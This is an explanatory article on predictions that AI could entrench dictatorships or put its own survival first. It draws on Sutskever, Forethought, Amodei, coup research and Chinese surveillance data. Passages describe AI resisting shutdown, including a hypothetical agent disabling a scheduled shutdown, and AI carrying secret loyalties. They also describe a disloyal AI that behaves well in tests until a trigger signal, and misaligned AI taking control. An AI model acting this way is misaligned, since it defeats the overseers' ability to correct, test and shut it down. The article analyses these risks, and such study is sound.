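# Predictions that AI could make dictatorships permanent or put its own survival first

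## The two predictions and where they come from

Some AI researchers and commentators predict that advanced artificial intelligence could make authoritarian rule extremely durable, perhaps permanent. Some predict that AI systems would put their own survival ahead of everything else, including human welfare. Either prediction could be true without the other. Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made both predictions in one documentary.

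### What Sutskever said in *iHuman*

*iHuman* is a 2019 film by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei about AI, surveillance and the companies and governments that control both. In it, Sutskever says that AI will solve disease and poverty but will also create new problems, including vastly worse fake news, more extreme cyberattacks and fully automated weapons. He then says, "I think AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships." In the transcript in Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)*, he doesn't explain how this would happen or name a country, and he goes straight on to how much more intelligent AI systems will be in 10 or 15 years.

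The survival claim comes late in the film, and Sutskever argues for it more fully. He says that the beliefs and desires of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly AIs that can do whatever a human can, will matter a great deal, so developers must program them correctly. Otherwise, he thinks natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". He does not expect such systems to hate people. He compares them to humans, who are fond of animals but build highways between cities, because the highways matter to them, without consulting the animals along the route. By default, he says, AGIs that are "truly autonomous and operating on their own behalf" would treat humans the same way. He says developers might fail because, if several of them race to build the first AGI, each has less time to make sure that its system cares about humans, so he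 wants countries to build it together.

The transcript has no speaker labels. The dictatorship line is in the same passage as a remark about "what we're trying to do at OpenAI", and Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. iHuman*, an article from the film's festival run, attributes the survival claim to Sutskever.

Schei filmed her interviews with Sutskever between 2016 and 2019, and the film premiered in Amsterdam in November 2019. Sutskever was talking about systems that nobody had built. The film's example of OpenAI's progress is a program that could write plausible short stories. Counted from the filming, his "10 or 15 years" ends between 2026 and 2034. The Guardian released its own cut, with later news clips added, in November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Many viewers first heard the predictions then and could easily have mistaken them for comments on ChatGPT.

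Sutskever was well placed to judge the technology. According to Mollman's *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and worked with him on AlexNet, the program that showed how well such networks could recognise images. He left Google in 2015 to become OpenAI's chief scientist and played a key part in its early language models. But the dictatorship claim depends at least as much on why governments fall as on computing, and this background doesn't make him an expert on that.

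### The dispute over control inside OpenAI

While Schei was filming, Sutskever also had a practical reason to worry about dictatorship. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would run the organisation, and Elon Musk wanted to be both chief executive and a major shareholder. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, warned him in an email that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They also told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", according to the *OpenAI email archives*. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk the same opportunity.

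The would-be dictator in these emails is a founder or laboratory head who controls the first AGI and gains political power through it. The sentence in *iHuman* could refer to such a person, or to an existing government that uses AI to stay in power, which is closer to what most of the film is about. The two possibilities need different evidence. Police use of face recognition is some evidence of how an existing government keeps control, but very little evidence of whether a company's chief executive could take over a state. Sutskever has continued to think about the first possibility. In testimony quoted in *A notable section from Ilya Sutskever's recent deposition*, he likened choosing who will be in charge of AGI to choosing between politicians.

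The emails are about how a dictatorship might begin. They show that the worry was sincere, but they add no support for the word "infinitely" because they contain no argument that a dictatorship would last.

### What the claims leave open

Sutskever claims that AI has the potential to make dictatorships permanent. This could still be true even if no permanent dictatorship ever appeared, so the claim is hard to refute and rather weak as a forecast. He also claims that AI will put its own survival first if developers fail to set the first AGIs' goals correctly, but he doesn't estimate how likely that failure is.

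Some of the coverage lost these qualifications. One Room With View's *iHuman review* (2020) said that, in the film's account, an AI-led revolt against humanity is "not a matter of if, but when", and listed "watertight dictatorships" among the ways technology will destroy us. The reviewer was summing up a whole film, and other speakers in it are blunter than Sutskever (one says "we will not control it"). Still, the review presents both predictions as certain, while Sutskever had presented one as possible and the other as conditional. He had also described indifference rather than a revolt. Other writers were more careful. Business Doc Europe, for example, kept the condition by introducing the survival claim with "otherwise" after the warning about programming AGIs correctly.

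The highway comparison illustrates what happens when a much stronger party is indifferent to a weaker one. Road builders displace animals because the animals are in the way of a project and cannot stop it, not because the builders fear for their own survival. The comparison would therefore apply even to an AI system with no interest in its own survival, provided that the system had large projects and enough power to carry them out.

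In a later interview for TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*, he used a more hopeful comparison, with human babies, who are helpless yet get far stronger beings to look after them. "Parents care very deeply about the well-being of their children," he said, and asked how that imprinting works. The gap in power is just as wide in this comparison, but the stronger party cares about the weaker one. His survival claim in the film also depended on whether developers can make a machine care in this way.

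### Terms

Authoritarian rule is government by a person or group that citizens cannot remove by vote or by law. Totalitarian rule also tries to control private life, belief and association. A military government that ignores what people believe as long as they stay off the streets is authoritarian but not totalitarian. In *iHuman*, one speaker says that the Chinese government intends to "socially engineer a dissent-free society", which is a totalitarian aim. Sutskever said "dictatorships", which covers both kinds of rule. Evidence that a government is intrusive does not show that it will last, because intrusive governments can be short-lived and fairly hands-off ones can last a very long time.

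Writers define AGI differently. In the film, it is a computer system that can do any human task "but only better", and the first AGIs are "dramatically more capable than humans". By 2023, Mollman reports, Sutskever was using AGI for systems that match humans and superintelligence for those that outmatch them. A workable middle definition counts as AGI any AI that can do essentially every task at least as well as a human. The choice of definition affects the argument because the highway comparison assumes that AGI is enormously more powerful than humans, and a system that only matched humans would not have that advantage just by being an AGI.

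Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or operators intend. Mollman's slightly wider definition also allows "ethical principles" as the target. The difference matters a lot for the dictatorship claim, because under the narrower definition an AI system that runs a dictator's secret police as the dictator intends is aligned.

A ruler who depends on AI to stay in power needs AI that obeys him, and a system that puts its own survival above all else won't obey him in the way he needs. Success at alignment, in the narrow sense of making AI obey whoever controls it, would therefore make the survival prediction less likely to come true and could make the dictatorship prediction more likely. Both could still come true, for different systems or at different times.

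An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. A terminal goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Suppose an agent is copying a large archive and disables a scheduled shutdown that would interrupt the copying. If it does this only to finish the job, survival is an instrumental goal, and the agent should not resist being shut down once the archive is copied. An agent with survival as a terminal goal would still resist. Sutskever's phrase "above all else" is much closer to describing survival as a terminal goal.

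### Three questions about dictatorship

The claim that AI could create infinitely stable dictatorships conflates three questions: whether AI helps rulers, whether it lengthens their rule, and whether it can make that rule permanent. Answering yes to one does not answer the next. AI might make policing cheaper and censorship faster without making a government less likely to fall, for example if plotters in the army gain as much from the technology as the ruler does.

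Arithmetic shows how the other two differ. A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it ends within the next year, given that it is still in power. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the regime lasts 1/*h* years on average, and its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The figures below are invented to show the scale of the effect.

| Hazard rate per year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
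|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically none |
| 2.5% | 40 years | 8% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

If a technology cut the rate from 5% to 2.5%, the average dictatorship would last twice as long. That would be dreadful for the people living under it, but more than nine in ten such regimes would still end within a century. AI would have to cut the rate fiftyfold to reach the bottom row. Even then, every regime would eventually end, as it would under any constant hazard rate above zero. A regime would have a real chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard rate kept falling towards zero, fast enough that the sum of all the yearly rates was finite.

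"Infinitely stable" is a very strong condition if taken literally. A more useful concept is a stable dictatorship, which has a very low chance of ending in any given year for a very long time. Some writers instead use the term "lock-in" for a point after which an important feature of the future is very unlikely to change.

### Three questions about survival

The survival claim similarly divides into three questions: whether a system acts to keep itself running or unmodified, why it does so, and whether it could succeed against people who wanted to stop it.

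Self-preservation here means only behaviour that keeps an AI system running or unmodified. Shutdown resistance is a narrower case, in which a model interferes with an attempt to switch it off. Neither term implies a particular cause, because the same act can have different causes. A model might block a shutdown because it has a task to finish, because it learned from stories in its training text that this is what AI does, because it misread its instructions, or because it pursues survival for its own sake. An outside observer would see a blocked shutdown in every case, but the cause determines what would fix the problem and whether the behaviour would recur in a different setting. Sutskever offers another kind of explanation, that systems which favour their own survival will tend to be the ones that remain, whether or not anybody wanted them.

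Whether an AI succeeds in keeping itself running depends on its capabilities. The film describes the first AGIs as very large data centres that use as much energy as 10 million homes. Such a machine is easy to find and depends on a power supply, so any wish it had to keep running would have little effect unless it could control the supply, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it on. The answer to the first question can be a clear yes even if a system fails at all of these.

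### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can establish what follows from certain assumptions, for example that an agent with nearly any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Argument alone cannot establish whether real systems meet those assumptions. Work on permanent dictatorship is still mostly theoretical, because no government has ever ruled with AGI and nobody can observe whether a regime lasts forever.

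The experience of governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance is mainly evidence about whether the technology helps rulers. It provides only a little evidence about how long they stay in power, because the tools are new compared with how long many regimes last, and a government that was secure before it bought cameras would probably look secure afterwards.

Experiments are the best way to find out what causes an AI system to put its own survival first. A researcher can change one sentence in a model's instructions, run the same scenario again and see whether the model still resists shutdown. But the researcher builds the scenario, often to provoke the behaviour, so the rate of misbehaviour in experiments is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Incidents outside experiments show what AI systems did when nobody had arranged a test of self-preservation, but investigators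 usually have to work out the cause afterwards from logs, without rerunning the incident with one thing changed.

Measurements of capability test whether a system could succeed, not whether it would try. Surveys of AI researchers measure opinion, so they can show whether Sutskever's worries are common in his profession. But the respondents, like Sutskever, are mostly experts in machine learning and not in the politics of dictatorship.

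## The argument that AI could make a dictatorship last

### Why past regimes ended

The argument that AI could make a dictatorship last depends on whether AI could remove the causes that brought earlier ones down. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a book chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines those causes. In highlights posted on the economics site Econlib in 2005, he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in its thirteenth year. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or whether these regimes were short-lived by accident. If it was an accident, later rulers could learn from the failures and hold on to power indefinitely.

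Caplan thinks succession is the main obstacle to a lasting dictatorship. A founder eventually dies, and the people who take over may not share his aims. A regime could try to raise loyal successors by shielding them from foreign ideas, but then it would fall behind its freer rivals. If it lets its future leaders see the outside world, they may lose faith in the system. He therefore sees great danger in any technology that solves the succession problem, and in any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer rivals to compete with or learn from.

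The most detailed argument that AI could remove these obstacles is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Besides succession, it covers regimes that collapse because of foreign armies, rebellion, or new technologies, which can spread new values as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. It distinguishes two kinds of rebellion. In the first, the soldiers and police on whom the regime depends launch a coup or stand aside while somebody else does. In the second, the rebels win even though the security forces stay loyal. To prevent the first kind, a ruler needs guards who will not change sides.

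Dictators also ruin themselves through bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes the dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose later, so he promotes loyal people over competent ones, and nobody well informed is left in a position to stop a disastrous order. Its examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Some writers expect AI to be an adviser that is both loyal and brilliant, which would spare the dictator from choosing between loyalty and competence, though he could still ignore its advice.

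The researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. The result was unpublished when Forethought cited it. If it is right, curing old age would do little by itself to make dictatorships permanent, which seems to count against Caplan's emphasis on succession.

But the average includes the many dictators whom rivals remove long before they would have died of old age. Immortality would extend a ruler's time in power much more if he had already dealt with his rivals. As an invented example, suppose a ruler has an 8% chance each year of losing power to plotters or invaders and a 2% chance of dying. He will rule for about ten years on average, and immortality would add two and a half years. If AI cuts the first risk to 0.5%, he can expect to rule for 40 years, and immortality would raise that to 200. Removing one cause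 of collapse therefore helps a ruler more when he has already removed others. If AI dealt with every cause except one, that one could still end the regime.

### Preserving a ruler's aims

Forethought makes three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. First, people could preserve detailed values and goals for a very long time without losing information. Second, they could build institutions, staffed by AI, that competently pursued those goals. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. These claims are about what is feasible, and the paper says little about whether anybody would do it.

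The first step in the argument is that AGI could let a ruler leave behind a mind as well as laws and speeches. Written instructions don't cover questions their author never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent years learning what the ruler wanted and how he would settle hard cases. Long after his death, the regime could start up a copy and ask it for a ruling.

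Stored data can decay, but engineers already know how to prevent that. Suppose five machines do the same calculation independently, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the regime accepts the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three machines are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three machines out of five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or 10 in a million, compared with 10,000 in a million for a single machine. With eleven machines, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion. Errors can build up over a long computation, so the machines have to compare answers at each stage, but the extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

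The calculation assumes that the machines make errors independently. If a shared fault misled all five once in a thousand times, the majority would be wrong about 1,000 times in a million, and adding machines would not help. Forethought recognises this problem for physical damage. A meteor that hit a computer would destroy every copy inside it, so the regime would have to keep copies in many places. But spreading copies out would not protect against a design flaw they all share.

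### Replacing soldiers and officials

Preserving a dead ruler's wishes is useless if nobody carries them out. At present, a ruler has to rely on people, who have their own ambitions and consciences. If AI systems aligned with the regime did the fighting, policing and administration, there would be no human soldiers to refuse orders or officials to change sides. A general strike would achieve little if the regime did not need anybody's work.

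This step assumes that developers can solve the alignment problem, which the paper acknowledges they haven't done. People currently understand less, it says, about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control each other. But it argues that a regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything much cleverer than its own inspectors. A dominant regime could also ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive safety methods. And the AI's values would only have to be close to the ruler's, since he might well prefer an AI that mostly agreed with him to a long line of human heirs, each of whom might move further from his views.

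The argument that a regime could use slow methods applies only once the regime is dominant. A government racing against rivals could not spend decades inspecting its AI before putting the AI in charge of the army. Forethought thinks alignment is likely to be solved given enough time and effort, but it is less confident about this step than about storing information or defending a dominant institution. If alignment fails, it expects misaligned AI to end up in charge instead of the dictator.

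### Preventing drift

AI that was loyal at first might not stay loyal. Error correction protects data from damage, but an AI that governs a country also has to learn, and even accurate learning could change its goals. This might not happen if its goals were separate from the rest of its thinking. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can change, and AGI may be similar. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. For example, an AI ordered to protect "the nation" would have to decide who belonged to it after centuries of migration.

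Forethought's main remedy is to limit the power of any system that has been learning for a long time. The regime could frequently reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts and have them discuss the answer. Systems that needed long experience could work under supervisors that had less experience. The regime could also take a majority vote among copies, but that only removes random drift, because if the same argument persuades every copy, they will all vote the same wrong way.

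The paper suggests preventing systematic drift by keeping AI systems away from whatever causes it. A regime frightened enough of drift could forbid some kinds of philosophy, or even stop technological progress so that its AI never faced a new kind of situation. Forethought considers stability on Earth for millions of years especially feasible because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Only a regime without serious rivals could safely stop progress, and one that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth.

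Testing has limits too, because a disloyal AI might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers could not fake. The signal could be the factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. Inspectors might catch such a system by reading its internal computations, if those turn out to be readable, or by supervising it whenever it received an unprecedented input.

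Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to eliminate, though it admits it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. "More likely than not" falls far short of the reliability a regime would need to last a million years. However, the doubt is about whether the methods would work at all, rather than about a risk that recurs every year.

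A living dictator can also change his mind. If the AI always follows his latest orders, his rule may be secure, but he can still change his policies. If it instead holds him to his earlier orders, he is no longer really in charge. Forethought's definition of stability allows for the first arrangement, in which only certain people's decisions can change an institution. Such a dictatorship would last only as long as the ruler or his successors wanted to keep it.

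### Suppressing rivals

The last step concerns enemies and rests on the paper's strongest assumption, that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The paper argues that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one, and that the absence of one so far is only weak evidence against this because the technology to run one is fairly new. Getting most of the great powers to accept a dictator's rule would be harder, and the paper identifies coordination between the parties as a much larger obstacle than cost.

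Once dominant, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person who was not reliably loyal. Forethought estimates the cost from the rental price of eight powerful AI chips, which was about $10 an hour in 2022. Together, the chips did roughly as much computation as a human brain, or more. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, far too much for a government to spend on its whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold each decade. Two decades at the slow end of that range would cut the cost to about $2,400 a year, and one decade at the fast end would cut it to below $300. The argument therefore depends on AI that can watch people as well as a person can, and on several more years of falling hardware prices.

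The regime might not need to watch everybody so closely. It would still have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving to found a rival power in space. It might not need to control what people believed, because people it did not depend on could disagree without endangering it. Such a regime could be authoritarian without being totalitarian. This fits the point in the abstract of *The totalitarian threat* that only a small fraction of the brutality of twentieth-century totalitarian governments was necessary to keep them in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state.

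In this step, Forethought is most uncertain about cybersecurity. Under centralised control, one successful hack might cause trouble everywhere at once, whereas in a divided world it would affect only some places. This is another case of the shared-fault problem, except that an attacker would be deliberately looking for the fault.

The methods the paper describes could preserve many kinds of rule and protect elections or human rights as well as a dictatorship, so the outcome would depend on who used them first. The paper also says that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from being locked in later.

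### What "infinitely stable" would require

A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough. The table below compares two constant rates with two falling ones, all of them invented. The third regime's yearly risk starts at 1 in 20 (5%), then falls to 1 in 21 the next year, 1 in 22 the year after and so on. The fourth regime's risk also starts at 5% but halves every ten years.

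| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 8% | practically none | none |
| Constant 0.5% | 78% | 0.7% | none |
| 5% at first, then 1 in 21, 1 in 22 and so on | 28% | 2% | none |
| 5% at first, halving each decade | 37% | 36% | 36% |

The third row shows that a steadily falling rate may not be enough. In its 981st year that regime has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling, but the risks still add up without limit, and it falls in the end. The fourth regime is less likely to reach its fiftieth birthday than the one with a constant 0.5% rate, but if it does get there it will almost certainly last for ever. (The 36% assumes that the rate drops in a step at the end of each decade. If it fell smoothly from the start, the figure would be nearly half.)

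Forethought gives one reason to expect a hazard rate to fall like this. A regime that isn't perfectly stable at first could invest enough to expect a few decades in power, use those decades to develop more reliable AI, and then expect a few centuries. Nobody has seen this happen, and the regime would be most vulnerable at the beginning. In the fourth row, four regimes in ten fall during the first ten years.

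For the rate to fall to zero, the regime must also face no fatal threats outside its control. Forethought cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if nothing else threatened it. Forethought argues that AI would be much harder to destroy than people. It could not catch a disease, and if an asteroid threw up enough dust to block the sun, it could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Even so, Forethought expects alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources to limit how long a regime could last. Even the strongest version of the argument therefore does not support "infinitely stable" in the literal sense.

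Forethought also points out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will eventually enter one. At an invented rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years would be 63%. But permanent democracy and human extinction would also count as such states, so this is not a reason to expect permanent dictatorship in particular.

### Amodei's four tools of autocracy

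A dictatorship could be very hard to remove even if it did not rule the world or last a million years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is mostly concerned with this nearer danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but that an autocrat with powerful AI would not face those limits. By powerful AI, he means millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

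He describes four tools. Swarms of millions or billions of fully autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen in the ruler's own country. AI surveillance could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. AI could spread propaganda through personal assistants that got to know people over years and gradually shaped their opinions. AI could also advise the ruler on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck" that would coordinate the other three tools and invent new ones.

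These tools would work against most of the old causes of collapse. Drones don't desert, surveillance finds plotters early, propaganda counters new ideas, and a good AI strategist would advise against mistakes like invading Russia. But none of the four solves succession. If the ruler died, his heirs would inherit the drones and could fight over them or decide to liberalise. Amodei's argument mainly supports the claim that AI could make a regime very secure while the same people hold power. For the regime to outlast them, it would need something like the stored mind Forethought describes, and a ruler willing to put that mind beyond his heirs' control.

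His evidence for the individual tools is uneven. The war in Ukraine shows that drones already matter in battle, though he notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. For propaganda, he points to people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots, and infers that much stronger systems could "essentially" brainwash many or most people. That is a big step, because someone who chooses an AI companion is already open to its influence, while a citizen may distrust an assistant precisely because the government supplies it.

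Amodei answers two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-powered conqueror. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never produce an obvious moment to retaliate. He accepts that deterrence may still work. The second is that defences will improve too, with drones to fight drones and better protection against hacking. He agrees, but only for defenders with comparably powerful AI. He worries that a country in the lead could pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

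A balance of power between countries would not necessarily help the people inside them. Amodei imagines several autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which cannot conquer one another but can each repress their own population because ordinary citizens have no powerful AI. This is his main difference from Caplan, who thought that the existence of freer countries would eventually weaken a totalitarian regime from within, as successors and officials saw the outside world and lost faith. That effect would be much weaker if AI replaced most of those people. But blocs that compete with one another cannot stop technological progress to protect their AI from drift, and any of them could still lose a war.

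Amodei says he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" anywhere in the essay. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, and his first proposed defence is to stop selling it chips and chip-making tools. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in that policy. He also lists AI companies, by implication including his own, among the possible threats.

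### Seizing power and keeping it

Much of the recent work on AI and dictatorship is about how someone could take power in the first place. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI better than top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. They see leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and think established democracies could fall this way.

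Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same report, gives three reasons for concern. An organisation's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use. And a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Wiblin's (2025) interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, discusses three ways to seize power. Plotters could turn the existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

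OpenAI's founders argued about this danger in their emails. As *AI-enabled coups* puts it, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power. AI that replaced those people would remove an obstacle to a coup and, later, to staying in office, so it could help both new and existing dictators.

Seizing power and keeping it are still different problems. A coup has to succeed only once, perhaps over a few days, against unprepared opponents. The new ruler then has to survive every year afterwards against opponents who are forewarned and may be acquiring similar AI. A temporary lead could therefore be enough for a coup but not for permanent rule. Evidence that coups are becoming easier might even count against stable dictatorship, since a dictator's own generals or head of AI development could overthrow him. Secret loyalties are a particular threat to a ruler who replaces his guards with AI,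 because he then has to trust whoever built the AI instead of the guards, unless he can inspect it himself.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to check their systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These safeguards would make coups harder in a democracy. The checks would also make a dictator's rule safer, so he would want them just as much. Buying from several suppliers could protect him from a single traitor, but it would also make him depend on more people.

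A dictatorship can mean one ruler's tenure or authoritarian rule in general, and AI could make authoritarian rule more durable while making individual dictators less secure. For example, a general with better AI could overthrow the ruler and take his place. A country could go through a long series of such coups without its citizens ever being able to remove a government.

### Whether free institutions would survive

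Dictatorships could also become more common without a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that democratic institutions rest partly on mutual dependence, since elites have needed the rest of the population as workers and soldiers. In his account, industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs, and they might withdraw from the rest of society altogether.

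Carvalho's argument extends Forethought's point about desertion from the security forces to workers in general. Soldiers can bring down a ruler by refusing to fight, and workers can put pressure on him by refusing to work. Both lose that power if the ruler no longer needs them. But Carvalho calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and it depends on machines that can replace people in physical jobs as well as desk jobs. The argument also treats elites as one group with shared interests, though elites who feared one another might still want courts and elections to settle their disputes.

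AI could also weaken a dictator's control. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society to control and one too weak to govern. AGI could make the state too strong by improving surveillance and enforcement, or too weak if companies and other private groups gained so much from it that the government lost its authority. Amodei worries about AI giving small groups the power of large ones, but that same change could leave a dictator unable to control his territory.

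Bullock and colleagues pay particular attention to officials who use their own judgement. A human official can decide not to enforce a cruel rule, or can enforce it slowly. As agencies automate such decisions, orders from the top would meet less resistance. A democracy could automate them simply to save money, and a later authoritarian government would then inherit an administration that already followed orders with little resistance.

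### Estimates of how likely it is

Very few people have estimated the probability of permanent dictatorship. Caplan, in a passage reprinted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His other estimates, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, depend heavily on world politics. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. The technology he gave estimates for was cheap genetic screening for personality. His estimate rose to 10% with extensive government regulation of screening and fell to 3% if parents remained free to decide for themselves.

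80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice on global problems, made a rough estimate that the chance of a dictatorship becoming entrenched in about the next century is about 0.3%. It multiplied a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

Much of the gap between this estimate and Caplan's 5% comes from the different lengths of time they cover. A risk of 0.3% per century, repeated independently over ten centuries, comes to about 3%. The similarity between 3% and 5% doesn't mean much, because both estimates are guesses and they describe somewhat different events. 80,000 Hours includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, whereas Caplan meant a world government.

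Most of the arguments about AI affect the first of 80,000 Hours' three numbers, the 25%. If Forethought is right about what AGI makes feasible, and AGI arrives this century, that number is much too low. But raising it to 100% would increase the total to only about 1.3%, because 80,000 Hours assumes that 19 out of 20 attempts would fail. It chose that figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and it says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

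## Evidence from governments that already use AI for control

The estimates of the risk of permanent dictatorship are guesses. But for more than a decade, governments have used AI far weaker than AGI to police and censor people, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed measurement comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They followed 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. In a database of news reports, they found 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, ranging from protests to threats of a boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which a police or security body hired a facial-recognition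 company. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, about 18 extra incidents led to 0.7 extra contracts, in places that signed 1.7 such contracts in a typical quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded after a quarter or so, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it.

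A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police without one causing the other. The economists therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, and it has no obvious connection with the police budget. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. Unrest predicted this way raised AI purchases even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The police also bought more cameras after unrest. In the year after they bought AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

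It was harder to find out whether the AI worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how different prefectures responded to weather that favours unrest. In prefectures that already had one standard deviation more police AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had bought cameras to go with the AI, the effect fell by at least half, but cameras without AI made no difference.

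The economists also tested other explanations. A well-run local government might both buy more technology and have fewer angry citizens, but AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks did not noticeably weaken the effect of the weather. A recent history of unrest did not noticeably weaken it either. These checks make it more likely that the police AI was responsible, but they can't prove it, because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. The main estimate is also imprecise. Its simplest version is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though the estimate reaches the usual 5% level once the economists allow for differences in population.

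The result shows that AI dampened surges of unrest, but it is much weaker evidence about the total amount. In the model, a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI has at most 0.15 fewer incidents per quarter in average weather, which is practically nothing. That figure also doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because police buy more of it in restless places. The economists write in a footnote that they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI "(yet)".

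Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers use the word "AI-tocracy" for a system in which AI strengthens a regime and the regime's purchases improve the AI. If this cycle continues, the effect on unrest could grow. But their data end before ChatGPT was released, and none of the prefecture-level incidents they measured could have brought down the national government alone.

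### How long dictatorships last and how they end

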